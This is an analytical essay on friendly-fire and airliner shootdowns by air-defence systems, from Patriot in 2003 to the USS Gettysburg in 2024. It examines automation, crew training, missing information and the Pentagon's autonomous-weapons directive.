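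The Army is also replacing its radars. The new Patriot radar, LTAMDS, covers every direction instead of a sector. It passed a production milestone in April 2025, with more operational testing planned for fiscal year 2026, according to DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*. A new version of the Sentinel radar began its operational test in early 2025 without production-standard radars, a realistic network or the weapons that would use its data. DOT&E doubted that the second half of that test would be adequate. A crew that wants an independent check on a track depends on the quality of these other radars as much as on the network that connects them.

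### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon also adopted general rules for weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. The first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A change in May 2017 only updated titles and references. The department rewrote the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), but Garamone (2023) reported in the department's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that its core "remains unchanged". Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a new working group but no major new limits.

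DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and "realistic" operational tests. The services must also establish training and procedures for these weapons and give trained operators easy-to-understand controls and displays. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

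The directive gives no way to measure whether a level of human judgement is appropriate. Hawley compares it with the older requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience had little effect on how the Army developed or used air defence systems. Both crews involved in the shootdowns had people at the consoles, and an official could have argued that the level of judgement was appropriate for a battery expecting missiles.

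The senior review probably would not have applied to Patriot's automatic mode either. The directive exempts human-supervised weapons that defend occupied sites against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and the Army justified the mode in much the same way. Under the 2023 text, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those approved earlier. A mismatch of this kind contributed to Patriot's failures in 2003. But the clause covers only modified weapons, so an unmodified one can be used in a very different war without a new review under it.

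Outsiders cannot tell how often the review happens. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. A defence official who was asked about this in January 2023 declined to discuss individual systems.

Neither version of the directive names Patriot. The clearest link is Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, according to his own commentary published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (Scharre 2023). In 2017 he wrote the preface to Hawley's paper and called the Army's experience with Patriot "vital" for understanding the role of people in automated weapons. The preface shows that he thought the shootdowns were relevant to the policy five years after drafting it, but not that they shaped the draft. Still,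 one of the directive's stated purposes, to reduce the likelihood of failures that cause unintended engagements, fits the shootdowns well.

The Army finished testing PDB-8 five years after the directive took effect. DOT&E found that the earlier training shortfalls had continued, but the test data supported the decision to field the software.

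## Comparison with other mistaken shootdowns

Both Patriot crews in 2003 used the same automated system, had much the same training and lacked information about the aircraft overhead, so their cases alone cannot show which of these factors mattered most. Comparing them with other mistaken shootdowns, in which these factors were combined differently, gives a rough test of each.

### Bode and Watts's study of air defence systems

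Since 2014, diplomats and campaigners at the United Nations have debated whether to require "meaningful human control" over weapons that choose their own targets. They generally treat air defence systems as acceptable because these work within narrow limits and a person can override them. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) disputes that assumption. Bode and Watts published it with the campaign group Drone Wars UK and want a treaty that requires meaningful human control.

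Watts and Bode began with *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021), which describes 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, from ships' guns to Patriot. For each system they recorded the history, targets, upgrades and reaction time, and which steps it carries out automatically. Some react far faster than Patriot. Goalkeeper, a naval gun, takes five or six seconds and can go from detecting one target to moving on to the next without human help. Crotale, a French missile system, reacts in about six seconds, which leaves the operator little time to object. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about ten times as long.

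Watts and Bode used only open sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and they acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Many capabilities are secret, public descriptions of autonomy are vague or contradictory, and outsiders don't know the crews' rules of engagement. Advertising is a particular problem because, as Bode and Watts point out, companies tend to emphasize autonomy when selling a weapon and downplay it at the United Nations. The catalogue is better evidence of how widely automation has spread than of how much any crew relies on it.

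Open sources rarely describe what operators do, so Bode and Watts studied accidents, which are better documented. They chose five: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They concluded that automation had left the operators with a very small role and made that role "impossibly complex".

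They argue that human control can become meaningless in two ways. In a particular engagement, the operator may have no chance to deliberate because the system works too fast or does too much that the operator cannot follow. Control can also shrink over decades. Gunners in the Second World War tracked aircraft by hand, even when a gunsight corrected their aim. Supersonic aircraft and missiles then cut the time to react, and designers automated one task after another. Each step had a good reason, but together they produced an unspoken norm that human supervision alone is enough control.

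Bode and Watts measure how much control an operator keeps using a five-level scale based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Like Sheridan's longer scale, it puts Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes on adjacent levels. Bode and Watts argue that these two levels can be equivalent in practice, because an operator who has seconds to approve is in much the same position as one who has seconds to object. This is true of an operator who accepts every recommendation, but not of one who runs out of time, as Echo Battery's crew did, because a system that needs approval would then not fire.

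Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful human control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice instead of over-trusting it. They also call for a way to abort. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on the first two conditions and probably the third.

The paper goes further and argues that the interaction between operator and machine matters more than the other two means of control, limits built into the weapon and limits on where and when people use it. The Tornado case does not support that ranking very well. Narrower missile criteria are a limit built into the weapon, and an approach route clear of the batteries is a limit on its use. Either might have saved the aircraft, even with the same Patriot crew, training and minute to decide.

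### What a study of failures can establish

All five of Bode and Watts's cases ended in a shootdown, which limits the conclusions they can support. This selection is understandable, because a crew that correctly holds its fire seldom prompts an inquiry.

Suppose nine in ten crews trust their system too much. Even if over-trust had no effect on accidents, an investigator who looked only at shootdowns would find it in about nine in ten of them. To learn whether over-trust matters, the investigator would also need to know how common it is among crews that spared friendly aircraft. A sample of shootdowns leaves out crews like Alpha Battery's and the many engagements in which a crew approved a correct recommendation quickly and with little thought.

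Failures are enough to establish Bode and Watts's more modest claim, that human control has become meaningless "in some situations", but not how often this happens or whether automation has made mistaken shootdowns more common than they would have been under manual operation. The same war also provides a counterexample to the claim about a spreading norm, since the Air Force responded to White's death by taking the decision to fire away from Patriot batteries altogether. Bode and Watts acknowledge such tactical changes but consider them too small to amount to a rethink.

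### Three airliners

The airliner cases differ from one another more than a single explanation based on automation would suggest.

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and members of the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, and the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code. The Navy's investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit what they see to what they already expect.

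This is close to the reverse of the Tornado case. The computer had the right data, but the crew told the captain something else, and he approved the launch based on their reports. If the crew had trusted the computer more, 290 people might have lived. A general instruction to doubt the computer would have been good advice in Kuwait in 2003 but harmful in the Strait of Hormuz. Both crews needed to know which of their sources to believe at that moment.

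Iranian forces shot down Flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences expected retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew of a short-range Tor missile launcher had failed to realign it after a move, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. This made the departing airliner seem to be coming from another direction. The operator could not reach his command post and fired without the required approval. Canadian officials have criticised Iran's account as incomplete, and it comes from the state whose forces shot down the plane. If it is accurate, the computer worked properly but the crew had given it bad information, and the approval rule failed because the operator broke it.

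Flight 17 provides the weakest evidence for this purpose, although investigators know a great deal about the missile. A Buk launcher in separatist-held eastern Ukraine destroyed the airliner on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. A Dutch court later thought it likely that the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. The launcher could fire using its own radar, without the separate radar vehicle that normally provides a wider view. But nobody from the crew has publicly described what the display showed or why they fired, so the case can illustrate a crew's isolation but provides little evidence about the effect of automation.

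### Patriot and Aegis

The Vincennes carried Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles and can run an engagement largely by itself. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared Aegis with Patriot in a 2024 study of automation bias. It found that the Army and Navy had different ideas of what the automation was for, though the two systems do similar work. The Army had taught Patriot crews to rely on a system that worked mostly automatically. Aegis crews adjust the degree of automation to the situation, giving the system more freedom under heavy attack and less when friendly traffic is nearby.

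If the difference between the services explains the 2003 losses, the Army's way of using automation was at fault, and another organisation could have used similar technology safely. This explanation fits Hawley's complaint that automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing. The standby order of 2003 was an improvised attempt at the kind of adjustment that CSET describes as normal on Aegis ships.

The comparison has confounding factors, however. A cruiser's captain has usually served for 20 years or more, whereas a Patriot officer might reach the console after eight months. The captain also has a large team in the ship's combat information centre and can talk directly to the carrier whose aircraft are overhead. If Aegis ships make fewer mistakes, any of these differences could be the reason. Aegis also did not prevent the Vincennes from mistakenly shooting down an airliner in 1988.

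### The USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later, and the press has described most of the unredacted text.

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that it had rejoined three days earlier. A shortage of supply ships had cut the group's planned training together before the deployment from ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). One official told the investigators, "We never really got a chance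 to learn from the integration."

The equipment was also unreliable. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks. The cruiser's IFF was worse, as it sometimes displayed old replies, did not show replies in Mode 5, or failed to match replies to the correct tracks. These faults were on the shooter's side, unlike the Tornado's IFF fault, so a jet with a fully working transponder was still at risk.

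Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest timetable, in Greenwich time. At about 17:00, Truman launched strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Gettysburg had not taken part in the planning, and the people on watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00.

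The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Navy expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, an official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*), and there were reports of more drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

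Several problems then coincided as the jets flew home. The watch in the combat information centre was changing, and the new watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. The cruiser had to reduce its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault, and observers on the ship believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

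The returning Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". The team took them for cruise missiles, and between 23:25 and 23:26 Gettysburg fired two missiles at them. The two crew members of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw a missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Both survived. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the other missile passed a plane length or two behind him. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

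At 23:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed that what others had called a cruise missile was showing as a friendly track, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The investigators found that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. But they also blamed people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about their doubts and relying too much on information from the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) calls this a lack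 of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and continuing to speak up, when a sailor sees a superior making a mistake.

The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failure contributed. This is hard to reconcile with its own list of faults, or with the passage quoted by TWZ, in which the investigators included the IFF and Link 16 problems among the circumstances of the decision. The investigators more likely meant that the faults did not excuse the decision. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

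### Whether closer human control helped the Gettysburg

Gettysburg had the safeguard that many people in the 2003 debate wanted for Patriot, in that a senior officer made the decision to fire. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the ship launched by itself. The computer had labelled the jets unknown, and people judged them to be missiles.

The main cause of the mistake was the belief that every aircraft had landed. In the Bayes calculation for Patriot, *N* stood for the number of friendly flights. Gettysburg's watch had in effect set *N* to zero, which means every alarm must be real, however poor the equipment. If three jets and two more missiles had been approaching and the ship could not tell them apart, an unknown track would have been a missile only 40 per cent of the time. The carrier's crew was bringing the jets in and must have known that some were still in the air, so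 the watch could have corrected the mistake by asking them a few minutes earlier.

Human control still had some value because it gave the captain a chance to ask that question, which an automatic launch would not have done. It may also be why nobody fired at the third jet, although the published accounts give no reason for that. But the captain made his decision under the same mistaken belief as everyone around him. A second person who shares that belief adds no more protection than a second battery with the same radar did on the night White died.

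Unlike the airliner cases, the Gettysburg case has a rough comparison group. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. More than 30 of the Navy's surface ships had taken part in sustained combat, and the Houthis had made over 200 attempts to attack naval forces, according to the investigation. If many of those ships had the same fault and did not shoot down their own aircraft, the fault alone cannot explain what Gettysburg did. It then becomes more plausible that the ship's long separation from the group, the shortened training and the confusion over that night's plan made the difference.

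This is only suggestive, because nobody has published how often the fault affected a friendly aircraft at a dangerous moment on other ships. The figures also do not prove that Aegis is safer than Patriot. The 200 attempts are a count of attacks, not of engagements by Aegis ships, and a single attack may have involved several missiles or none that came near a ship.

The Navy responded much as the Army had after 2003. It spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and began 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group had accumulated. A ship's captain can see some of that risk, but only a more senior commander can add up the whole group's failing equipment, missed training and unfamiliar plans before combat.

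### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US Air Force F-15Es crashed in Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six people aboard ejected safely. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, according to Schogol's *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident*. Kuwait's army said only that it had confronted "hostile aerial targets" at dawn, according to Fox News' *3 US warplanes shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (2026). Early reports speculated that Patriot was responsible, but neither statement names a weapon. The latest official figures, compiled by the Congressional Research Service, list the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). Until someone publishes which weapon fired and why, the case is not evidence for or against Patriot, its automation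 or its crews.

### Automation, training or missing information

Among the better-documented mistakes, only the shootdown of White required automatic firing. People decided to fire at the Tornado, Flight 655, Flight 752 and the Super Hornets. A wrong label from the computer was not necessary either, since Aegis identified the airliner correctly in 1988 and labeled the Super Hornets unknown in 2024. Automation matters more in explaining particular steps. It falsely reported a missile to the Patriot crews, who believed it, and on 2 April it responded to an order to prepare by launching.

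Both crews were poorly trained, but in different ways. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little practice in judging the computer's labels, while Gettysburg's crew had trained too little with the rest of its strike group. Even with better console skills, Gettysburg's crew might not have known which jets were still flying. Still, about 40 American Patriot fire units went to war with much the same training and software, and most shot down no friendly aircraft. The Patriot training made a mistake more likely but not certain, and the same is probably true of Gettysburg's.

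Missing information appears in every case, partly by definition, because a crew that knew it was aiming at a friendly aircraft would not fire. It is more useful to compare where the information was. In each case, somebody else on the same side, or in the same country, could have supplied a fact that the person deciding whether to fire lacked. Aboard the Vincennes, the information was on the ship's own consoles. In the Gettysburg's case it was on the carrier, and in the Tornado's it was in the coalition's flight plans. For Flight 752, Tehran's air traffic controllers had it. White's controllers presumably knew where he was, though no public account describes what they could have told the battalion.

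| Case | What the machine reported | What the human decided | What information was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight 655, 1988 | An aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code | The captain fired after his crew reported a descending fighter | An accurate account of what the ship's own consoles showed |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | The crew fired in self-defence | That a Tornado was due back, and that its IFF was dead |
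| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile heading for the battery | An officer ordered launchers to ready, apparently not meaning to fire | A check from outside Patriot, and perhaps an awareness of the firing mode |
| Flight 17, 2014 | Not publicly known | The crew fired, probably at what it took for a military aircraft | Probably a wider view of the air traffic |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft on a false bearing, by Iran's account | The operator fired without approval | The launcher's true heading, and an answer from the command post |
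| Super Hornets, 2024 | Unknown tracks | The captain fired at two jets | That jets were still in the air, and that the ship's IFF was faulty |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
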